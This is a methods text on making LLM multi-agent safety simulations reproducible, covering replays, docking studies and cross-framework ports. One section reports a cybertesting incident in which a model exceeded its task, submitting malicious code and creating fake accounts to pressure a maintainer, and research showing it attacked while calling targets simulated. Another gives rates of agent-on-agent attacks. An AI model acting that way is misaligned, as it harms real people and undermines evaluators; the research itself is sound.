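Saved states also let researchers question agents without disturbing the run. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, the software archived every agent's persona, memory and conversation history at eleven checkpoints. The researchers gave personality tests to the copies, so no agent in the running world remembered being tested. In the fishery, a researcher could ask a frozen copy of John what the quota is. A correct answer would show that the quota is in his memory store, but not that he retrieved it before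 fishing, because asking about the quota makes the retrieval rule more likely to find it.

The same researchers continued one world three times from its final state. They left the first continuation unchanged, and the active agent took 49 actions. In the second, they gave that agent the memory and conversation history of an agent that had fallen silent, and it took none. In the third, they gave the silent agent the active agent's memory and conversation history. This had a much smaller effect, raising the silent agent's actions from 0 to 4.

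The worlds of the 49 unaltered agents produced between 2,022 and 2,530 messages, a difference of 25%. The swaps may have indirectly caused some of that difference, but the researchers had not fixed any random seeds, so even identical branches would have diverged. One branch per condition is therefore too few, and several unchanged branches are needed to show how large a difference chance can produce.

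### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

A replay reruns a particular incident with one fact changed to test an explanation for it. One investigation used replays to study a cybersecurity test of a single model, so it is evidence about the method but not about groups of agents.

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

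One possible explanation was that the model thought the maintainer was part of the test. In its first report, in August, AISI could not yet say how far the model had believed this. The institute then investigated how alignment failures had contributed to the incident (AISI, 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos 5 in simulated replications of the evaluation and asked it questions about the evaluation's scope. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence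 of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Changing one fact in such a replay can test whether the model attacks because it sincerely believes the situation is simulated. Researchers could, for example, tell the model that the maintainer is a real person with no connection to the test. If the belief is the cause, the model should attack less often. An unchanged attack rate would count against the explanation without ruling it out, because the replay is a simulation and the model may not believe the statement. Asking the model directly helps, but its answer may not reflect what guided its actions.

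Rare behavior also requires many replays. If the original rate is 9 in 43, or 21%, detecting a drop to 10% takes roughly 170 replays of each version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

In the fishery, researchers could rerun a month in which John took 20 tons, adding a sentence that says a real village depends on the lake. They would also need a second run with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If John takes less in both runs, the interruption rather than the fact about the village changed his behavior.

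### Reading the results for the fishery

Suppose the five fishers agree on 8 tons each, the lake collapses anyway, and the design calls for simultaneous choices. The table below shows which results point to which cause. Researchers should fix any fault that the scripted fishers reveal before moving on to the other columns, because a faulty resolver would distort every branch. More than one row can apply, for example if one fisher forgets the quota and takes a large catch, and the others retaliate.

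Researchers can attribute the collapse to the agents, as in the last two rows, only after the other explanations have failed. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the models, personas and prompts tested, so researchers still have to vary the wording. If the study added something to the game, such as a private channel, they also need a placebo before attributing the collapse to it.

| Scripted fishers | One language model among four scripted fishers | Branches from before the collapse | Likely source |
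|---|---|---|---|
| The 20% rule leaves 32.8 tons instead of an empty lake | Its catch depends on its place in the order | Changing the turn order saves the lake | Scheduler |
| The quota-reading script takes 10 tons instead of 8 | It exceeds the quota only when the prompt omits it | Restoring the quota to the prompts saves the lake, and adding an unrelated memory does not | Memory |
| The recorded catch differs from the request | It asks for 8 tons and the record shows more | Replacing the parser or game master with checked code saves the lake | Parser or resolver |
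| All results are correct | It exceeds the quota with the quota in its prompt | None of these changes saves the lake | The agents individually |
| All results are correct | It keeps to the quota | None of these changes saves the lake, but replacing the other fishers with scripts does | Interaction among the agents |

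## Docking and replication in agent-based modeling

Control runs use the same code as the experiment they check, so a default that nobody thinks to vary stays in all of them. Agent-based modelers can also look for such defaults by rebuilding the model, or adapting a different program to do the same job, and comparing the results. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) named this docking, after the joining of dissimilar spacecraft in orbit. They knew of only one earlier example. The individuals in these models follow written rules, so any difference between two versions beyond chance must come from the software.

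### The first docking study

Robert Axelrod had built a model to study how cultural differences can persist among neighbors who influence one another. Villages occupy fixed cells on a square grid, with up to four neighbors each. In the standard version a village has five cultural features, such as dress or language, and each feature has one of fifteen values. The program repeats three steps:

1. It draws a village at random.
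2. It picks one of the village's neighbors and one feature.
3. If both villages have the same value for that feature, the drawn village copies another of the neighbor's features, one on which they differ.

Similar neighbors therefore become more similar, while villages with nothing in common never interact. A run ends when every pair of neighbors is either identical or completely different. Axelrod then counted the remaining cultural regions, which are connected areas of identical villages. His most surprising finding was that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the territory grows.

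Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, was a much larger program than Axelrod's, with about 20,000 lines of code to his 1,500. Its agents roam a landscape in search of sugar and can also trade, fight, reproduce and pass on culture. Epstein and Axtell set out to reproduce Axelrod's results in Sugarscape. They worked from a draft of his paper and deliberately did not use his source code. They turned off movement, limited the agents' vision to the four adjacent cells and put an agent on every cell. They also removed the wraparound edges of the landscape and replaced Sugarscape's rule for cultural influence with Axelrod's.

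Axelrod's program drew villages with replacement, while Sugarscape drew agents without replacement, by going through a shuffled list and then reshuffling it. This difference seemed too small to address.

The team compared the number of regions the two models produced in twelve settings. Nine settings used a 10×10 grid with different numbers of features and values, and ten runs of each model. For these, the team used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one model's results tend to rank above the other's. The other three settings varied the grid size, with 40 runs of each model. For these, the team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 40 runs of each model, a gap above 0.304 is significant at the 5% level.

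Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was the 20×20 grid, where Axelrod's model ended with an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape with 9.23. The test statistic was 0.5, meaning that for some number of regions, the share of runs with that many or fewer differed by 50 percentage points between the models.

The eleven agreements vary in strength. In five, both models ended with a single region in every run, so those settings could reveal only a large fault. In another, averages of 3.2 and 5.3 regions counted as agreement because ten runs per model were too few to rule out chance. Axtell and colleagues were uneasy about a test that is easier to pass with fewer runs.

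Axelrod spent five and a half hours considering possible explanations for the 20×20 mismatch, including bugs in either program. The most likely was the small difference the team had left in place. Axtell then changed Sugarscape to draw agents with replacement, which took ten minutes. The average on the 20×20 grid rose to 14.8, and the two models' results were now statistically indistinguishable in all twelve comparisons. Only the drawing rule had changed, so it is a convincing cause of the mismatch. The team's explanation of the mechanism, that cultures converge further when influence is more evenly spread, is more tentative.

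The difference was larger than they had assumed. They expected that sampling with replacement would activate most villages once per round, and only a few more often or less often. But in 400 random draws from 400 villages, about 37% of the villages get no turn, 37% get one and 26% get two or more.

### Ambiguities and effort

The four researchers had to meet in Ann Arbor to settle what Axelrod's draft left unclear. The draft, for instance, made the chance of interaction proportional to the similarity of two villages, and Axtell had programmed that. Axelrod's code instead picked one feature at random and let the villages interact if it matched. The two methods are equivalent (for example, villages that share two of their five features interact 40% of the time under either), but Axtell could not tell from the text which one Axelrod had used.

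Two months after the meeting, while preparing to write up the results, Axtell found a more serious error. Sugarscape was changing the wrong agent. In Axelrod's model the active village copies its neighbor, whereas Sugarscape changed the neighbor to match the active agent. This matters at the edges of the grid. A corner village has only two neighbors, and each of them picks it one time in three, so under Sugarscape's rule it had two thirds as many chances to change as the average village. Axtell corrected the rule and regenerated the published data.

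Axelrod logged 23 hours and Axtell 37, not counting time spent writing the paper. Their task was easier because Axelrod's model was simple enough to describe almost completely in prose, Sugarscape's code was easy to modify, and Axelrod still had the results of all 210 of his original runs.

The team also used the docked model to run new experiments. When they let 100 agents move around the sugar landscape while keeping Axelrod's rule for cultural influence, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. Many cultures therefore persist in Axelrod's model because the villages don't move.

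### Three levels of equivalence

Axtell and colleagues distinguished three standards for calling two models equivalent:

| Level | Definition | Example from the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical identity | Both models give exactly the same numbers | Five scripted fishers leave the same stock every month in both frameworks |
| Distributional equivalence | The models give distributions of results that statistical tests cannot tell apart | The lake collapses about equally often, and in similar months, in both frameworks |
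| Relational equivalence | The models show the same relationships among their results | Removing the monthly conversation increases over-fishing in both frameworks, by different amounts |

They did not expect numerical identity from any model with random elements, and chose distributional equivalence as their standard. The results on the 20×20 grid failed that standard at first but still met the relational one, because Sugarscape, like Axelrod's model, produced fewer regions on the 20×20 grid than on the 10×10 grid. Axelrod cared about this pattern, in which the number of regions rises and then falls as the grid grows.

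The right level of equivalence depends on the claim. A study that reports how often models over-fish needs distributional equivalence, since finding half that rate in a second framework would contradict its result. Relational equivalence may be enough for a claim that scarcity makes agents greedier, but researchers have to specify the relationship beforehand because two sets of results will nearly always have some pattern in common.

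### The tag model of cooperation

In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) proposed that agents can sustain cooperation by helping others who resemble them, even if nobody returns favors. Each of 100 agents has a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. When an agent meets a randomly chosen agent, it donates if the difference between their tags is no greater than its tolerance. The donor loses 0.1 points and the recipient gains 1. At the end of a generation, the program compares each agent with another chosen at random, and the higher scorer gets an offspring that inherits its tag and tolerance, with occasional mutations.

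In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt the model and got nearly the same results as the original in most settings. But with two meetings per generation, agents donated in 42.6% of meetings, compared with 4.3% in the published results. Either program could have been at fault, so they produced a second, independent implementation. It also gave 42.6%, which suggested that the error was in the original program or its description.

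The cause was a missing rule for ties. Riolo and colleagues had written that the agent with the higher score gets the offspring, without specifying what happens if the scores are equal. Edmonds and Hales tried three rules, with these donation rates:

| Meetings per generation | Published | Ties broken at random | Current agent wins ties | Other agent wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
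| 2 | 4.3% | 42.6% | 4.4% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |

The original program almost certainly let the current agent win ties. The effect is probably large because agents who neither give nor receive all score zero, and so tie. If the current agent wins every tie, each of these agents replaces itself. If the program breaks ties at random, some leave two offspring with the same tag, and these can start donating to each other.

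The tie rule changed only a few of the published figures, but there was a more damaging problem in the settings where all the versions agreed. Edmonds and Hales changed the condition for donating from a tag difference "no greater than" the tolerance to one "less than" it, and donation fell to 0.0% in every setting. Two agents with identical tags have a difference of zero, and tolerance can't go below zero, so the original rule forced every agent to donate to its own clones. Nearly all donations went to clones. When Edmonds and Hales added slight noise to the tags of offspring, so that they were no longer exact clones, donation with three meetings dropped from 73.7% to 4.0%.

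They also set every agent's tolerance to zero. With random tie-breaking and three meetings, agents still donated 75.3% of the time, which suggests that tolerance is unnecessary. But donation disappeared under the tie rule that matches the original program, so this finding depends on how the program breaks ties.

The original claim was that donating to others with sufficiently similar tags can establish cooperation. Edmonds and Hales narrowed it to compulsory donation to others with identical tags, in populations whose members can copy themselves exactly. Roberts and Sherratt had already objected that similarity stops being a reliable guide once agents with identical tags can choose how to behave. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002) conceded in their reply, *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, that agents in the model always donate in some circumstances. The replication showed that almost all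 of the cooperation came from such donations.

### The ethnocentrism model

Axelrod and Ross Hammond simulated agents of four colors on a 50×50 grid. Each agent has one rule for whether to help agents of its own color and another for whether to help agents of other colors. In every period, agents start with a 12% chance of reproducing. Giving help lowers that chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3. Offspring need an empty neighboring cell, and each agent has a 10% chance of dying. In the long run, about three quarters of the agents were ethnocentric, meaning they helped only their own color.

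Uri Wilensky programmed a first replication while listening to Axelrod present the model in 2003. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, describe the long effort to make it agree with the original. They and Hammond chose distributional equivalence on three measures as the standard, with ten runs of each version:

| Version | Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | Cooperative actions | Ethnocentric agents |
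|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.5% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| First replication | 88.1% | 79.7% | 69.1% |
| After correcting the measures | 87.0% | 80.0% | 67.8% |
| Final replication | 88.7% | 76.8% | 74.7% |

The first suspected cause of the mismatch was the timing of agents' actions. In the original model, agents acted one at a time, while in Wilensky's version both members of a pair acted together. William Rand changed this, and the results stayed the same. He and Wilensky then proved that the difference could not affect the results, because the benefits and costs add up to the same totals before any agent reproduces.

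The next problem was a measurement error. A graduate student working with Axelrod had added the original model's measures to Wilensky's program and mistook the variable "cc-count" for the number of mutually cooperative encounters, when it actually counted agents with an altruistic strategy. Correcting the measures made the overall match slightly worse. Wilensky and Rand report that even the first measure now differed significantly, with a t-value of 6.0, but their published means and standard deviations give only about 1.6, which is not significant.

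Two differences in the code did matter. Wilensky's agents reproduced before they interacted, so new immigrants had no chance to earn a higher reproduction rate first. This made the population smaller and the results more variable. His program also went through the agents in the same order every period, giving those near the top of the list first claim on empty cells. Hammond noticed this while talking with Rand. After Wilensky and Rand fixed both differences, the first and third measures matched.

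The quoted 2003 description places interaction before reproduction and has agents reproduce in random order. A good description therefore doesn't prevent mistakes unless someone checks the new program against it line by line.

Cooperation was still 2.6 points too high, a significant difference that persisted when Wilensky and Rand averaged over 100 runs of their model. They set this discrepancy aside because Axelrod and Hammond's main claim concerned ethnocentrism. The replication supported that claim, at least for the settings in the original paper. But by the standard Wilensky and Rand had chosen, the replication failed on one of three measures, and they never found the cause.

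### Run length and hidden assumptions

A replication can reproduce the original results and still overturn the conclusion. In a 1986 model, Axelrod studied whether people will keep to a norm if they punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish violators. He ran the model five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold every time. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, ran it 1,000 times for a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. It collapsed much sooner when they made the punishment for not punishing one tenth as severe, or used other reasonable rules for choosing who reproduces. They point out that nobody had the computing power for such a test in 1986.

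The fishery has the same weakness. If the fishers take a total of 50.01 tons every month, the lake survives the twelve-month run and is empty in month 13.

A second dispute shows that finding an artifact doesn't always invalidate the claim. In 2002, Michael Macy and Yoshimichi Sato published a model that linked higher trust in the United States than in Japan to greater mobility. They also warned that too much mobility could destroy trust. Will and Hegselmann (2008), in *A Replication That Failed*, could not reproduce the evidence for the warning. Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, then took the assumptions from the source code, used the same random seeds and obtained similar results. The code made newcomers wait one full round before they learned from their experience in the market. When Will removed the delay, mobility no longer affected trust.

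Macy and Sato replied that Will had left the learning rate at its maximum of 1.0. At 0.5 and without the delay, trust in strangers nearly doubled as mobility rose from 0 to 0.2, then declined. They said they would now use Will's version. The new result is consistent with their hypothesis but does not reproduce the published evidence for it, because trust in the original model at first fell slightly as mobility rose and turned down again only at a mobility of 0.9. They lowered the learning rate after the result had failed at 1.0, so the new result needs to be tested at other learning rates.

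### Applying the rules to language-model agents

Axelrod (2003), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, particularly emphasized replicating other people's simulations, and he wrote or co-wrote four of the five models in these cases. Authors who are less committed to replication may be less willing to share data and answer questions, so the cases probably make replication look easier than it usually is. They can't show how common artifacts are, but they support several working rules.

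Wilensky and Rand advise replicators to build a first version from the published description before they read the code or contact its authors. Someone who reads the code too early may copy its accidental features without noticing. If Edmonds and Hales had started from the original program, they would probably have copied its tie rule and reproduced the 4.3%. The code becomes useful once the replication's results differ from the original's, because it can help explain why.

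This rule is harder to follow with language models because the exact wording of a prompt is part of the model. A few paragraphs were enough to describe Axelrod's villages, but a replicator who paraphrases John's persona has changed the agent. Ye and colleagues found that merely rewriting a persona as bullets can sharply reduce a language model's cooperation. Ecologists' ODD protocol, a standard format for describing agent-based models, can help with the rules of the lake, but replicators still need the full text. They should copy the personas, rules and questions word for word, and independently rebuild the scheduler, memory retrieval, parser and event resolution. Some frameworks also add their own text, which replicators can find only by logging the final prompts.

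Authors should publish the result of every run, because averages can hide large differences. The average collapse month is 6 both for a framework where the lake always collapses in month 6 and for one where it collapses in month 2 in half the runs and month 10 in the rest. For the fishery, a full record would include each month's stock and every fisher's request and catch.

Such records remain useful for language-model simulations, but they go out of date as replication targets. Axelrod's old output was a fair target because his program would have given similar results at any later time. A provider can update or withdraw a language model, and that change alone may make this year's fishery results differ from last year's. Replicators therefore need to run the original and rebuilt simulations in the same period, with the same model version. Models with downloadable weights make this easier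 because anyone can archive them.

Replicators also have to reproduce the measures. The misread "cc-count" could have led Wilensky and Rand to look for a fault in the wrong part of the program. For the fishery, the simplest safeguard is to convert both frameworks' logs to one format and score them with the same code. This is as practical with language models as with scripted agents.

The most demanding rule is to trace each mismatch to a specific cause, then change that one detail and check that the mismatch disappears. Classical modelers can test many possible causes because each agent decision takes little computation. Edmonds and Hales ran each setting 30 times for 30,000 generations, with 100 agents and three meetings per agent in each generation, for a total of 270 million donation decisions per setting. Matching the 210 runs of the first docking study would take up to 12,600 catch decisions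 in the fishery simulation, plus the conversations and memory updates, and testing each new possible cause would require more runs.

Replicators can do much of this work with scripted fishers. The drawing rule in Sugarscape, the missing tie rule and the unshuffled list all distorted the behavior of agents that followed fixed rules, so replicators can look for faults of this type first. When a fault depends on wording, they may be able to trace a mismatch to one component, such as memory retrieval, without finding the exact line responsible. If they can't explain a difference, they should report its size and leave the cause open, as Wilensky and Rand did with cooperation.

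## Rebuilding a simulation in a second framework

A port is a simulation rebuilt from the same written specification in a different framework. If the fishery collapses about as often in the port as in the original, a default in one of the two frameworks is unlikely to be causing the collapses. No research group appears to have published a port of a multi-agent safety simulation along with a test of whether the two versions are equivalent.

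Researchers can rebuild a simulation in a second framework by combining classical docking with recent work on language-model agents. They would write a specification, choose the second framework, compare the two programs by progressively looser standards, and swap components between them if their results differ. The first two steps have published precedents. The last two are proposals, although one group has varied components within a single framework.

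### Existing reproductions

Three groups have reproduced GovSim, all within the GovSim software. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, copied the published code, updated its dependencies and repaired its setup files. They then ran the fishery simulation three times for each of eight original models. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fishery for twelve months in every run, and the other six models depleted it within two months, as in the original study. Three survivals in three runs are weak evidence, since a model with a true survival rate of 37% would survive all three runs one time in twenty.

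*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) also reproduced the original findings about model size. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that some newer small models, notably a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, can sustain the resource too.

The reproductions also tested Piatti and colleagues' finding that agents cooperate much better when the prompt asks them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Curvo and colleagues confirmed the improvement. With the added instruction, GPT-3.5's lake lasted twelve months instead of one. But the instruction also includes a specific number of tons and a statement that the stock will shrink if every fisher takes more than that. Silverio and colleagues compared several kinds of instruction and concluded that the improvement came mainly from the number, not the moral principle.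 Rerunning the original code could confirm the effect but could not show which part of the instruction caused it.

Writing independent code for a simulation can expose faults that rerunning the original code would repeat. Curvo and colleagues wrote their own extension to GovSim for groups of different models while the GovSim team was releasing one, and found a bug in the team's version.

The closest precedent for a port comes from Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026), in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*. They rebuilt another group's echo-chamber simulation in their own framework, SiliSocS. The agents in it hold opinions, read those of their neighbors in a network and update their beliefs once a simulated day. Sarangi and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini five times per condition and compared the changes over a run with the published ones:

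| Network | Polarization, published / rebuilt | Disagreement between neighbors, published / rebuilt | Correlation with neighbors, published / rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few agents have many links) | +0.584 / +0.590 | −0.471 / −0.362 | +0.670 / +0.579 |
| Small-world (mostly local links) | +0.584 / +0.520 | −0.185 / +0.023 | +0.400 / +0.296 |
| Random | +0.936 / +0.460 | +0.164 / +0.048 | +0.486 / +0.353 |

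Sarangi and colleagues call this a qualitative reproduction. Polarization and correlation with neighbors rose in every network, and the scale-free results were close to the published ones. But the random network polarized most in the published results and least in the rebuilt version, so a claim about which network polarizes most would not have been reproduced.

The cause of the mismatch is unclear. When Sarangi and colleagues reran the original group's code, its results also differed from the published ones, so chance or changes in the model may explain much of the mismatch. A cleaner test would compare the port with fresh runs of the original code.

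### Step 1: Write the specification

The ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details) has been the standard format for describing agent-based models since 2006. It covers a model's purpose, entities and their variables, order of events, design concepts, starting state, input data and submodels, which are the rules of behavior. The fishery's regrowth formula and a scripted fisher's rule of taking 20% of the stock are both submodels. But ODD has no standard place to record how a program assembles John's prompt and extracts a catch from his reply.

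Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, propose an extension that fills this gap with five blocks:

| Block | What it records | Example from the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| A. Cognitive architecture | What an agent stores, retrieves and can do | The formula that scores John's memories |
| B. Identity | The persona's exact text and layout | John's persona, written as prose |
| C. Inference configuration | Model version, provider and settings, for every model in the system | One record for the fishers' model and one for the embedding model |
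| D. Behavioral submodel | How the program builds each model call and turns the reply into an action | John's monthly catch |
| E. Validation | Number of runs, controls and sensitivity tests | Scripted fishers and 40 live runs |

Block D is the heart of the extension, with fifteen items for each type of model call. Some of the entries for John's catch might be:

| Question | Entry in the specification |
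|---|---|
| When do the fishers choose? | All five see the same opening stock, and no catch takes effect until all have answered |
| Which past events does John read? | The ten highest-scoring memories, oldest first |
| Where in the reply is the catch? | The last number after "Answer:" |
| Which answers are valid? | Whole tons, from zero to the current stock |
| What happens after an invalid answer? | The program repeats the same prompt up to three times, then stops the run and logs the failure |
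| What does the framework contribute? | The library's version, and every line it adds to the prompt |

Published papers often omit details needed to rebuild a simulation. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 language-model simulations and checked whether a reader with the paper and its linked files could determine each choice or would have to guess. They could not fully determine 77% of the items on building prompts and interpreting replies. The retry policy was missing in 85% of the papers that they could score on it, and 93% did not report how often parsing failed. None of the 28 fully specified its main model call.

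The 77% includes partial descriptions, so it is less stark than it sounds. By the study's item counts, the papers gave no usable information in 43% of cases and an incomplete description in another 34%. One person did all the scoring with a new rubric, so the figures are rough.

GovSim was among the 28, and its description left 20 choices open, compared with an average of 25. If each choice had only two options, programmers could build about a million different versions without contradicting the paper.

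To see whether such choices matter, Downes and colleagues rebuilt a published naming game. In each round, paired agents choose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they match and losing 50 if they don't. The 24 agents remember their last five rounds and usually settle on one letter. Downes and colleagues built a baseline and seven versions that each changed one choice, and ran each of the eight 20 times:

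| Version | Runs that settled on the letter M | Average rounds to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 35% | 16.1 |
| Memory as a narrative instead of a table | 45% | 15.6 |
| Memory in JSON, a data format | 30% | 17.6 |
| Oldest memories first | 45% | 19.9 |
| Score added up over the whole game | 35% | 14.9 |
| A different method of pairing agents | 55% | 19.4 |
| Random letter after an unreadable reply, with no retry | 35% | 15.3 |
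| Model addressed as a player instead of an outside observer | 100% | 5.3 |

The original paper tells the model to predict a player's choice from outside, an instruction that readers can easily overlook. The last version instead tells the model that it is the player, as most programmers naturally would. That mistake alone raised the share of runs that settled on M from 0.35 to 1.00.

The other six versions stayed within statistical noise of the baseline, but with 20 runs, the baseline's 95% interval is 18% to 57%, so the test could have missed a sizable effect. Retry policy mattered little here because fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable, but it could matter more with a less reliable model.

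Downes and colleagues also replaced the original models with a single one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used different settings. Their experiment therefore measures the sensitivity of their own version and doesn't show how the original would have responded. There is a separate dispute over whether such results reflect training data.

The specification has to include the story as well as the rules. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version of GovSim with the same mathematics in which housemates remove trash instead of catching fish. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month of every fishery run but kept the house livable for all twelve months. Someone porting the simulation who replaced the fishery with a mathematically equivalent story would be testing a different situation.

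A specification can also be a file that software reads. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (Amini, Benajiba and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for defining an agent system once and running it in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Oracle's WayFlow. An adapter translates the file for each framework, and a set of conformance tests checks that the outcomes are consistent. Performance still varied between frameworks. AutoGen did better than the others on complex reasoning but was slower, and CrewAI took longer for limited gains in accuracy. A common specification therefore doesn't remove the framework's influence, so these files are useful for measuring it.

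Automatic translation copies any mistake in the file into every version, which is a drawback for docking. It is safer for a second programmer to write the port from the specification without seeing the original code, as Wilensky and Rand advise for classical models. The programmer should list every question the specification doesn't answer, so that the original team can add the answers to it before anyone compares results.

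### Step 2: Choose a framework with a different control structure

A library similar to the original may share its defaults. If the original simulation uses LangGraph, where the developer sets the order of steps, a better test is to rebuild it in a framework where the agents or the environment determine what happens next.

Orogat and colleagues built a test suite, MAFBench, to compare frameworks of all these types. They studied nine and kept the model fixed within each comparison. To measure overhead, they asked a trivial question 50 times and separated the time spent waiting for the model from the time spent in the framework's own code. They included their own minimal environment-based framework because Concordia was the only established one of that type.

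| Framework | What controls the next step | Median response time | Time outside the model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The developer's graph | 0.55 seconds | 1.7 milliseconds |
| CrewAI | The agents | 0.74 seconds | 16.5 milliseconds |
| Minimal build | The environment | 0.52 seconds | 13.7 milliseconds |
| Concordia | The environment | 30.6 seconds | 28.6 seconds |

The minimal build has the same control structure as Concordia but about 1/2,000 of the overhead, so the delay can be attributed to Concordia's implementation.

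The same approach could help with misbehavior. Suppose the fishery collapses more often in Concordia than in LangGraph. A third version could be a short program that stores the stock, calls the five fishers and applies the catches in code. It would show whether environment-based control is enough to cause the difference. If the short program behaves like the LangGraph version, the researchers should look for the cause in Concordia's components. This use of a minimal build is a proposal, since MAFBench measures speed, memory, accuracy and coordination, not collusion or over-fishing. Orogat and colleagues also ran most configurations only once.

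There is some direct evidence that a safety measure can change with the framework. Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MASEval*, built the same agent designs in three frameworks and ran them with three models. One of their tests measures how often an agent resists attacks by another agent during a conversation. They kept the attacker the same throughout. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed in the travel-planning version:

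| Model | smolagents | LangGraph | LlamaIndex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84.8% | 60.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 73.3% | 85.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.2% | 95.8% | 94.7% |

GPT-5-mini was the model most resistant to attacks in smolagents, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant in LangGraph and LlamaIndex. Attacks on Gemini 3.0 Flash succeeded 40% of the time in LangGraph and about 6% in LlamaIndex. On average, changing the framework moved the score by 20.1 points and changing the model moved it by 16.8. In a real-estate version of the test, changing the model had the larger effect, at 17.6 points compared with 16.0 for the framework.

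Emde and colleagues deliberately left each framework's built-in prompts, tool handling and error handling unchanged. This reflects the choice a developer faces when picking a library, but it means the results can't be used to identify which default made an agent easier to attack. They also warn that individual results are noisy.

Other studies have found much smaller framework effects on ordinary tasks. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that twelve frameworks were within 1.4 percentage points of one another in average accuracy, and attributes the failures of several others to poor control of memory and program flow. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that the gap between frameworks shrank from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then 0.9 over three generations of Claude models.

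Those tasks have correct answers, and strong models can reach the same answer by different routes. John's choice between 10 and 12 tons has no correct answer for the frameworks to converge on. The shrinking gap is a reason to expect fewer gross failures in a port that uses a current model, but it is weak evidence about whether the fishers will be equally greedy.

Concordia is a sensible second framework for a fishery simulation built in LangGraph because it gives control to the environment and has built-in support for simulated worlds. CrewAI would also change the control structure, but the next step requires comparing prompts, and Orogat and colleagues could not retrieve all of CrewAI's internal prompts.

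### Step 3 (proposal): Climb the docking ladder

The comparison can work through the three levels of equivalence from classical docking in order, beginning with the strictest. It starts there because tests with prepared replies need no calls to a live model, and any fault they miss will distort the later results.

| Source of the fishers' decisions | Required agreement |
|---|---|
| Scripts or recorded replies | Numerical identity |
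| Live model | Distributional equivalence |
| Live model under two conditions | Relational equivalence |

#### Scripts and recorded replies

For the exact comparison, researchers replace the language model with a small program that returns prepared replies. The scripts from the control runs are a good start, but the port also needs tests of unusual situations, where programmers are most likely to have made different choices. A first attempt might produce results like these, which are invented:

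| Scripted test | Original | Port | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fisher takes 20% of the stock in the prompt | Empty lake in month 1 | 32.8 tons left | The port calls the fishers in turn |
| Each fisher asks for 30 tons from a full lake | About 20 tons each | 30, 30, 30, 10 and 0 tons | The port serves the first fisher first |
| Luke's reply contains no number | The program asks again | Luke catches nothing | The port enters zero |
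| The stock is exactly 5 tons | The run continues | The run ends | The port treats "below 5" as "5 or less" |

All four faults have exact causes, so the programmer can correct them without debating how much difference is acceptable. If the specification was ambiguous, the programmer should correct it too.

GovSim allocates scarce fish at random, and two libraries may turn the same seed into different random numbers, so both programs should read their random numbers from one shared list. If memory retrieval uses embeddings, both programs should also use the same stored embeddings.

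Recorded replies test the programs on real model output. The researchers save all the replies from a finished run of the original and feed them to the port in the same order. If John's fourth reply leads to a catch of 10 tons in one program and 12 in the other, the fault is in the parser or in event resolution.

This replay can miss differences between the prompts. The recorded John answers the same way even if the port has left the quota out of his prompt, so the stocks could still match perfectly. A stricter version returns a recorded reply only when the port's prompt matches the original word for word, and stops at the first mismatch. When a framework adds text that the researchers can't remove, they should keep a list of the remaining differences, since any of them could affect a live model.

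#### The live model

With a live model, researchers should not expect the two frameworks to agree exactly, even at a temperature of zero. They should use the same model version, provider, temperature and output limit in both. They should also alternate runs of the original and the port, so that if the provider changes the model partway through, the change affects both sets of runs.

Comparing single decisions is a useful intermediate test. Suppose the researchers save twelve situations from earlier runs and, for each one, ask for John's catch 50 times through each framework. That takes 1,200 model calls, as many as 20 full runs use for catch decisions. If both frameworks send the same text with the same settings, the catches should differ only by chance. A clear difference means the requests differ somewhere, such as in the output limit or in whether the persona is in the system message (the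 model's standing instructions) or the user's message.

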